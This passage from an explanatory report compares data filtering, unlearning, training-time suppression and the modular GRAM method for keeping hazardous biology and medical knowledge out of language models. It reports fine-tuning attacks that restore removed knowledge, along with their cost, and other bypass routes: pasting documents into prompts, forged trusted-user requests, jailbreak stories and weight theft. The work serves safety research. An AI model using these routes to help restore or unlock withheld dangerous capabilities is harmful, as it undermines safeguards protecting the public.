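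To measure how much training it takes to restore medical knowledge, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model of the same size did. The table gives the results for their largest models, which had 1.03 billion parameters and were trained on roughly 20.6 billion tokens. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Steps | Share of the original training text |
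|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 2 to 3 | 0.0005% |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 4 | 0.0007% |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 6 | 0.001% |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 51 | 0.01% |

Suppression raised the number of steps needed about twentyfold, but only from three to 51. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these step counts are small in absolute terms. Suppression's advantage over filtering grew with model size, from threefold at 113 million parameters to twentyfold at 1.03 billion. Nobody knows whether it keeps growing in models hundreds of times larger. Glarou and Jaggi also trained each model only once, so some of the trend could be luck.

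The timing of the suppression matters a great deal. In a test at 521 million parameters, the reversed steps were applied to a model that had already finished training, using the same medical documents. Restoring its medical knowledge then took barely more text than after filtering alone. When the steps were spread through training, it took 13.5 times as much.

A side experiment on a smaller model showed, as RMU did, that a model's poor performance on a subject doesn't reveal how hard the subject is to restore. Training software keeps a running record of past adjustments and uses it to shape the next one. When the ordinary and reversed steps shared one record, the model's loss on medical text rose by 11 points, compared with half a point when each had its own. Yet both models needed almost exactly the same amount of text to recover. A developer who checked only how badly the finished model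 did on medicine would have preferred the version with the shared record, even though it was no harder to undo and did far more damage to the model's performance on biology.

Glarou and Jaggi also found less benefit from token filtering than Rathi and Radford had. Undoing it took about 1.5 times as much text as undoing RMU, compared with 13 times as much in the earlier experiment. Glarou and Jaggi used smaller models, applied RMU to a model they had already filtered, and tuned it separately for each model size. Still, the advantage of token filtering over other methods seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

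### From 100,000 tokens to 300 million

Two results on filtered models differ but do not contradict each other. One model regained its medical loss after training on 100,000 tokens, while another resisted training on 305 million tokens of biology, about three thousand times as much.

The two studies measure recovery differently. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions of fact, while Glarou and Jaggi stopped fine-tuning when the model predicted medical papers well enough. A model can improve at that by picking up the vocabulary and layout of such papers, possibly in a few steps, without learning which drug treats which disease. Glarou and Jaggi checked this on their models of up to 521 million parameters. When the largest filtered model had matched the unfiltered one at predicting medical papers, it was still no better at medical questions than before the fine-tuning, and by their measure slightly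 worse.

The filtered models in the medical study also had a smaller gap to close. At 1.03 billion parameters, document filtering had raised the loss on medical papers by only 0.21. Medicine is a broad subject that overlaps with biology, chemistry and everyday writing about health, so a model can learn a lot about how medical papers read from the text that the filter leaves in. The biology filter targeted a much narrower set of facts.

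The two figures also measure different things, since the model had caught up after 0.10 million tokens, whereas 305 million is only the length of the attack. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the fine-tuning settings that restored the loss fastest, and a better-tuned attack on the biology models might have got further. Those models were also almost seven times as large and had read about 27 times as much text.

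| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rathi and Radford | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Biology related to weapons | Medicine | Medicine |
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters | 1.8 billion | 1.03 billion |
| Main figure | 305 million tokens | 7,000-fold | 2.09 million tokens |
| What it measures | How long an attack the model resisted, judged by questions of fact | How little the model had learned | When the model again predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered one |

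The biology result is more relevant to someone worried about weapons, because facts matter more there than the style of scientific papers. But it comes from a single experiment on one subject. Even 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the text those models had trained on.

### Who can put the subject back

Restoring a model's knowledge of a subject by fine-tuning requires the weights, the right text and computing power. Computing power is the cheapest of these. The attack on the biology models took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $136 if each chip rents for $4 an hour.

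The text can cost far more. O'Brien and colleagues note that their documents came from a collection that covers more than biology and cost over $200,000 to build, including its tests. They estimate that an attacker might spend tens of thousands of dollars and need a lot of help from experts. A genuinely dangerous collection could be even harder to assemble, because its builder has to know which documents matter and be able to get them. For medicine, by contrast, the attacker used a free public archive of research papers. Filtering therefore protects most when the missing text is rare or secret, and very little when anyone can download it.

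Someone who steals a model's weights can write the examples needed to remove a trained refusal. But to restore a subject that was filtered out of the training data, they need material that teaches it. An expert with a good library might manage that, but would also need the model's help less.

The developer is in a much better position than the thief to restore a missing subject. It has the weights, the chips and probably the documents it removed, already sorted by subject. Rathi and Radford expect that a developer could train the missing material back in fairly efficiently, because filtering has most of its effect early in training. If a government wanted the subject restored, the developer would need a training run and new safety tests in addition to signed approval.

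An ordinary user of a hosted model can fine-tune it only if the developer sells that as a service, and the developer can then inspect the text the user submits. A false story like the one the hackers told Claude in 2025 can get past a refusal, but it can't make the model produce facts it never learned.

### Supplying the missing text in the prompt

A user may be able to supply the missing facts by pasting a document into the conversation. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. Only an expert should have known the answers without the summaries, but they were obvious to anyone who had read them. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well when given the summaries.

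A search tool has much the same effect, because it puts web pages into the text the model reads. A developer who filters a subject out of the training data and then connects the model to the internet gives it access to part of that subject. O'Brien and colleagues answer that the model adds little in such cases, since the person could have run the same search. That is a fair answer for a single fact, but less reassuring if the model can find forty papers, translate six of them and combine the results, which would take an untrained person much longer.

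The test does not show whether filtered models can do that, because each question needed only one short passage that contained the answer. A model never trained on a subject may be able to copy a fact from a page but not detect that two pages contradict each other. Rathi and Radford worry that very capable future models could instead learn a subject from a few examples in the prompt. They argue that filtering would still help, because the model would have to reason at length about the unfamiliar subject, giving a classifier that monitors the reasoning more evidence.

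Circuit breaking was weak against fine-tuning but worked better against attackers who put the answer in the prompt. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking still failed most of the questions. But none of the models withstood an attacker who fine-tuned first and then pasted in the documents. That attack requires access to the weights, so adding circuit breaking makes more sense for a hosted model than for one whose weights are published.

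The same weakness lets the developer make exceptions quickly. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the sensitive documents in a database that the model can consult only when working for a trusted user. In a disease outbreak, a vaccine laboratory could get access within minutes, while retraining might take weeks. But only an ordinary permission limit would protect the database, so an impostor who passed as the laboratory would get the documents too.

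### What else the model loses

A filter removes a subject for everybody. The question set behind the biology filter covers viral vectors, the modified viruses that doctors use in gene therapy to carry genes into cells. A researcher in that field would get a worse assistant, and vetting could not fix that unless the developer supplied the documents or kept a second model. Rathi and Radford propose keeping two models, a filtered one for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users. A developer could also try to put the sensitive knowledge in a removable part of the model.

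Mistakes in a data filter are slow to correct. Anthropic could retrain Fable's biology classifier when it blocked too much, but a developer whose data filter removes too much has to train the model itself again on the missing documents. Filters do remove too much. Glarou and Jaggi set theirs to catch 99% of medical documents, and in their test fewer than half of the documents it caught were medical. They accepted this because a filtered model's knowledge of the subject recovers quickly if even a few relevant documents get through.

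The damage is greatest in neighbouring subjects. For their models with 1.03 billion parameters, Glarou and Jaggi report how much each method raised the loss on the correct answers to test questions:

| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
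| Document filtering with suppression during training | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

A rise of 0.44 means the model gave each token of a correct biology answer about a third less probability on average, and a rise of 1.01 means nearly two-thirds less. Suppression harmed biology performance less than RMU or token filtering did, and was also the hardest of the four to undo.

Rathi and Radford found a smaller effect. Their filtered models did slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology exams and about as well on less closely related subjects. In the weapons study, the average score on four general tests fell by half a percentage point with the strictest filter and rose a little with a milder one. O'Brien and colleagues add that removing so much text might affect a model in ways that standard tests miss.

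A model can give confident answers about a subject it was never taught. The model that blamed botulism on social media gave no warning that it lacked medical knowledge, and a worried parent might not recognise the answer as nonsense. Developers would therefore want a filtered model to decline questions on the missing subject, which adds a permission limit to the capability limit. Rathi and Radford tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject missing from its training. After the same refusal training, the model with the stricter token filter refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

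### A choice for every new model

A filter affects only the model whose training data went through it. The next model starts from random weights and learns whatever its own data contains, so the developer has to decide again whether to filter.

Developers often have to decide whether to teach a model a subject. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in less than three months, and OpenAI followed GPT-5.6 with GPT-6 Astra just as quickly. Not every release requires new pretraining, and outsiders usually cannot tell which ones do, so developers may face the full choice less than four times a year. But later stages of training can also teach a subject. O'Brien and colleagues filtered both the main collection of training data and the smaller, more specialised one they used at the end.

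Rathi and Radford's filter was about ten times less effective when they switched it on 40% of the way through training than when it ran from the start. A developer who decides to filter partway through training therefore has to accept a much weaker limit or start again.

Running the filter each time takes little compute. The whole process took O'Brien and colleagues about a day and a half on 80 chips. The bigger drawback is losing the subject, because customers in medicine or biology may prefer a competitor's model that still has it, and competition had already led Anthropic to weaken its promise to pause. A company can drop the filter by leaving out one step when it prepares the data for its next model, without retraining an old one.

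By August 2025 several large developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. If one of them stopped filtering, the public would probably learn of it only from tests of the new model. If the model's weights had already been published, it would be too late to recall it.

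## A model whose dangerous knowledge sits in a removable part

Filtering virology out of a model's training data withholds it from vaccine researchers as well as attackers, and training a separate model for every combination of subjects would be very expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method, which trains a single model and steers most of what it learns about each sensitive subject into a small part that the developer can switch off or delete.

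Roland and colleagues call the method GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Most of them work at the software company AE Studio, and two work at Anthropic. The research is preliminary, and they state that Anthropic has not applied the method to the models in its products.

### How GRAM works

A language model is a stack of similar layers. In each layer, a component called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the numbers that represent a token. GRAM keeps this component as the core and puts a much smaller MLP beside it for each sensitive subject. A subject's module therefore consists of one small piece in every layer. The layer adds up the outputs of the parts that are switched on:

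h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

h_in is the list of numbers that enters this stage of the layer, and h_out is the list that leaves it. E₁ is the core, E₂ to E_N are the modules, and N is the number of kinds of text, counting general text as one. Each m is 1 if its part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on, so m₁ is 1.

The developer trains and serves the model in four steps:

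1. It labels each batch of training text as general or as belonging to one sensitive subject.
2. On virology text, the core and the virology module make the predictions together. Training always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time, half the time in the main experiment.
3. On general text, training always updates the core. In 20% of these batches, a randomly chosen module also runs and gets updated, so that the core works well with or without modules.
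4. When it serves the finished model, the developer sets m to 0 for every subject the user may not have.

The core learns from some virology text, so it is not quite the same as a model that never saw any. The developer has to choose how much of this learning to allow. More of it makes the core better in general but also puts more knowledge of the sensitive subject into the part that every user gets.

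### The compute ratio

To find out how much a model knows about a subject, Roland and colleagues compare it with a baseline, an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the text. They define the compute ratio as

CR(M, D_i) = L_i⁻¹(ℓ(M, D_i)) / L_i⁻¹(ℓ(M_BL, D_i))

M is the model under test, M_BL is the baseline, and D_i is a set of test documents on subject i. The loss ℓ(M, D_i) measures how badly M predicts those documents. L_i(s) is the baseline's loss on them after s steps of training, and the inverse function L_i⁻¹ gives the number of steps the baseline needs to reach a given loss.

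Suppose the baseline trained for 20,000 steps, and a model without its virology module predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did after 10,000. The compute ratio for virology of the model without the module is then 0.5. This doesn't mean it knows half as much virology, because much of any virology paper is ordinary English, which a model can learn to predict from other text. Even a perfectly filtered model would score well above zero. The ratio also can't be compared with Rathi and Radford's 7,000-fold slowdown, which came from comparing models of different sizes on a different subject.

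### Stories about aliens

The first test used two million computer-written children's stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics. Roland and colleagues trained a 26-million-parameter model with a separate module for each of four topics. For comparison, they trained five filtered models, one on the 44 general topics alone and four on those 44 plus one of the four topics with modules.

The alien topic scored 0.99 with its module on and 0.69 with all the modules off, the same as in the filtered model, which was trained without any alien stories. In one story opening, a boy called Samuel hears a strange whirring outside his home. The model continued the story with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

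Turning the module off barely affected the model's performance on some topics. Stories about bygone eras still scored 0.90, and filtering was no more effective. The model presumably learned most of what it needed from the other 44 topics.

The researchers also varied how often the core learned from the four topics. The average score on switched-off topics rose from 0.69 when the core never did to 0.89 when it always did, and the core's own score rose from 0.90 to 0.97.

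### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The models in the main experiment had 800 million parameters, and each was trained on about 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The sensitive text covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, with about 40 million tokens on each. Lisp, an uncommon programming language, stood in for a specialised or private body of code.

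Roland and colleagues report these compute ratios, averaged over five settings, one with every subject off and four with a single subject on:

| Method | General text | Subjects left on | Subjects turned off | Turned off, then fine-tuned | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 5 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Filtered model with adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 1 |
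| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 1 |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains onto a finished model. In this case, the finished model had been trained only on the general text. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about a subject.

To imitate an attacker, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 512 passages on each forbidden subject, about 0.5 million tokens, for up to 200 passes and kept the best result. This closed about a tenth of the filtered models' gap to the baseline and a fifth of GRAM's, but more than four-fifths of the unlearned models'. GRAM's removal was therefore somewhat easier to undo than filtering, but much harder to undo than unlearning.

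Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up completely after 0.1 million tokens of medical papers. One possible reason for the difference is that Roland and colleagues deliberately included general scientific papers in the core's training text. Their filtered models had already learned the style of scientific papers, so fine-tuning could not produce a quick gain by teaching it.

The scores behind the averages differ widely between subjects. With only the virology module on, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. The published averages imply a score of about 0.7 on virology when its own module is off. Lisp has a distinctive vocabulary and layout, while cybersecurity shares a lot with ordinary programming. The model with adapters showed the same pattern, so the overlap between subjects is a more likely cause than a fault in GRAM. A developer who tried to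 remove hacking skills this way would probably remove much less than the average suggests.

### Scale and savings

The researchers repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and trained larger models on more text. They left virology on and switched the other three subjects off. GRAM's average score on those three fell from 0.70 in the smallest model to 0.42 in the largest, and filtering gave nearly the same scores. After fine-tuning, the smallest GRAM model scored 1.09, above the baseline, while the largest reached only 0.45.

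The second trend partly reflects the test's design. The attacker always had 0.5 million tokens of text, which was about a fifth of the smallest model's training text on a subject but only about 0.2% of the largest's. An attacker with better resources would presumably use more text on a bigger model. The results for the two largest sizes also come from a single training run each. And because every score is relative to a baseline of the same size, the bigger models were still better in absolute terms at the subjects they had lost, even though their scores were lower.

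Training GRAM takes as much compute as training one ordinary model, while training five filtered models takes five times as much. GRAM's advantage grows with the number of module combinations needed, and four modules that can each be on or off allow sixteen. GRAM never trained with all four modules on, yet it scored 0.95 on virology in that setting. The model with adapters fell to 0.78 when all its adapters were on.

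GRAM also handled missing labels better than filtering did, which matters because nobody can label a whole training collection perfectly. The researchers removed half the labels and trained models with 400 million parameters. Filtering treated the unlabelled text as general, so the model learned the sensitive subjects from it and scored 0.85 on them, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. GRAM ran every module on unlabelled text, and a module that had already specialised in virology seems to have absorbed most of what the model learned from the unlabelled virology papers. But the researchers removed labels at random, while a real classifier would tend to miss the same kinds of document consistently.

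### What the experiments leave open

Roland and colleagues describe their attacker as limited. They expect an attacker with much more text or computing power to recover some of the dangerous knowledge even from filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with hundreds of times more text than Roland and colleagues used, and nobody has reported a test like that on GRAM.

The tests measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether a model without its module could help someone plan an experiment. The models also had not had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training could strengthen or weaken the separation between core and modules. Nobody has shown that the method works in a model as large as the ones companies sell, and Roland and colleagues concede that developers may not want the added complexity.

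### One switch, two kinds of limit

For a user whose account has no virology module, GRAM is a capability limit. The module's weights are not used to compute the answer, so a clever prompt can draw out only what the core knows. Fable 5, by contrast, kept its ability to hack in the weights used to answer every user. A GRAM user without the module can still paste virology papers into the conversation, as with a filtered model. A reader raised this under the forum version of Roland and colleagues' paper, and a reply noted that the developer of a hosted model could watch for such material.

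For the developer, the same arrangement is a permission limit. The developer has the module and can restore the model's knowledge of virology by changing a 0 to a 1. If a manager orders the change, no technical obstacle prevents it, so the limit depends entirely on who may give that order and who checks it.

A module can also be partly switched on. When the researchers multiplied a module's output by a number between 0 and 1, the model's knowledge of that subject returned gradually as the number rose, while its performance on general text stayed the same. This gives the developer finer control, but running a virology module at half strength weakens the model's harmless and dangerous knowledge of virology alike.

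*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes deciding who gets which module by checking the user. Since users can lie about themselves, the model would refuse requests in sensitive categories by default and answer them only for people who prove who they are. An identity check costs less than $2 per user and leaves a record for investigators. For the riskiest categories, the paper suggests requiring an official certificate for handling dangerous pathogens.

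### An invented epidemic

Suppose a new virus breaks out in two countries. On Monday, their health agencies ask an AI developer for help with diagnostic tests and vaccine candidates, and they need it by Friday. Assume, generously, that GRAM works in a full-sized assistant.

| | Filtered model | GRAM, with the developer holding the module | Fully capable model behind safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
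| Time to release after approval | Probably weeks | Minutes | Minutes |
| A jailbreak by an ordinary user | Unlocks little | Unlocks little | May unlock virology |
| A forged request that the developer believes | Gets nothing at first | Gets virology | Gets whatever the exemption covers |
| Theft of the weights | The thief has to teach the model virology | The thief gets virology if he also takes the module | The thief gets virology |

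The filtered model would probably miss the deadline. The adapter experiment gives a rough idea of the work involved. Researchers taught virology to a model that had read only general text, using about 40 million tokens of virology and the same amount of general text. Together, these equaled 0.5% of the original training. For a commercial model that took 100 days to train, 0.5% would be half a day, but collecting the text and testing the new model would take much longer. In the meantime, the agencies could paste papers into the prompt.

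With either of the other two designs, the developer can give an agency access within minutes, by switching on the module for its account or relaxing a classifier for it, if the developer has already tested the model in that state. Deciding whom to trust takes longer. GRAM's advantage over safeguards is that everyone else's model still lacks the dangerous knowledge in the meantime.

A real outbreak suggests that trusted responders can get access quickly. On 17 May 2026 the World Health Organization declared an emergency over Bundibugyo Ebola, a strain with no licensed vaccine. Twelve days later OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind, its restricted model for the life sciences, to selected American and allied public health and biodefence bodies. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* that the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations was using the model for vaccine work on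 that outbreak. He does not say that the outbreak prompted the programme, and OpenAI had already worked with several government laboratories. An unknown clinic in the affected region would have found it harder to prove that it could be trusted.

Posing as that clinic is also the obvious choice for a forger, because in an epidemic real requests arrive in a hurry from unfamiliar people in unusual places, and a developer's delay may lead to deaths. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help to enhance pathogens or toxins. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, says these users were scientists, so checking only scientific credentials might not have stopped them. Wybitul's certificates would stop more impostors, but some countries don't issue them. He suggests approving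 researchers there by hand, and forgers would try to get in that way.

The filtered model is the safest of the three against a forged request because it lacks the dangerous knowledge. The forger would have to keep up the story through weeks of retraining. With GRAM, one successful lie unlocks the whole virology module. The nuclear and cybersecurity modules stay locked, and the developer can keep running a classifier on the account. But a classifier has trouble telling an attacker from a vaccine researcher. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious use of Google DeepMind's models, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine.

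GRAM's protection against theft depends on how the developer stores the model. If the core and the module are on the same server, a thief who takes both can switch the module on.

### Deleting the module

A developer could delete the virology module after training. Roland and colleagues suggest doing this before releasing a model's weights publicly, because people who downloaded the remaining core could not switch the module back on. They would have to teach the core virology, as they would with a filtered model.

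After deleting the module, the developer would still have the core, the chips and probably the sorted documents, so it could train a replacement with something like 0.5% of the original computing. Deleting the documents as well would do little to prevent this, because the virology text in the experiment came from Europe PMC, an archive of research papers that anyone can search. The main drawbacks of deletion are that retraining would cause a delay in an epidemic and that vetted laboratories would lose the module in ordinary times.

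### Giving the module to someone else

The developer could instead hand the module to another custodian, such as a public health institute. The American government once did something similar with its atomic bombs, keeping the cores apart from the casings. Anyone trying to get the full model through forgery or theft would then have to deceive or rob both organisations. The module would be easy to move, since in the 5-billion-parameter model it has about 351 million parameters, or about 0.7 gigabytes at two bytes each.

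Unlike a bomb, the module is a file that can be copied. A custodian that lends it out for use in an epidemic cannot be sure that the borrower kept no copy. The custodian also cannot easily verify that the developer that trained the module deleted its own copy.

The custodian can't simply run the module on its own computers and send back the results either. The layer formula adds the module's output to the core's in every layer, and the 5-billion-parameter model has 47 layers. The two organisations would have to exchange data 47 times for each token, which would be very slow over a long distance. In practice, one of them has to hold both parts while the model runs, and a developer is unlikely to give its core to a health institute.

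Encryption could partly solve this problem. The developer could encrypt the module and split the key so that neither organisation can unlock it alone. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting models from the most capable states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose similar methods within a single company. They require two people, one of them a specially vetted custodian, to approve operations on the most sensitive weights. They also want chips that decrypt weights only inside the chip, so that whoever runs the machine cannot copy them, but they find that the chips now on sale still fall short.

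Two-person approval can cause dangerous delays in an emergency. According to the government guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on, organisations should weigh that risk where public safety needs an immediate response. If the institute's key holder is unreachable on Monday, the agencies have to wait until a deputy can act.

The institute would also need its own way to verify requests, such as a known telephone number at each health ministry. It would also need a new module for every new model, because a module works only with the core it was trained with.

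The burden of this arrangement depends on how often people need the module. If it stays locked except in an outbreak, the institute might handle a few requests a year and could examine each one closely. If fifty laboratories use it every week, the institute will have many routine requests to approve, and the developer will have good commercial reasons to ask for a standing permission. The developer could avoid some of that pressure by training two virology modules, one for everyday laboratory work and one for the most dangerous material, and giving only the second to the institute. In the experiments, neighbouring subjects were only weakly separated, which suggests that this would be hard to do well.
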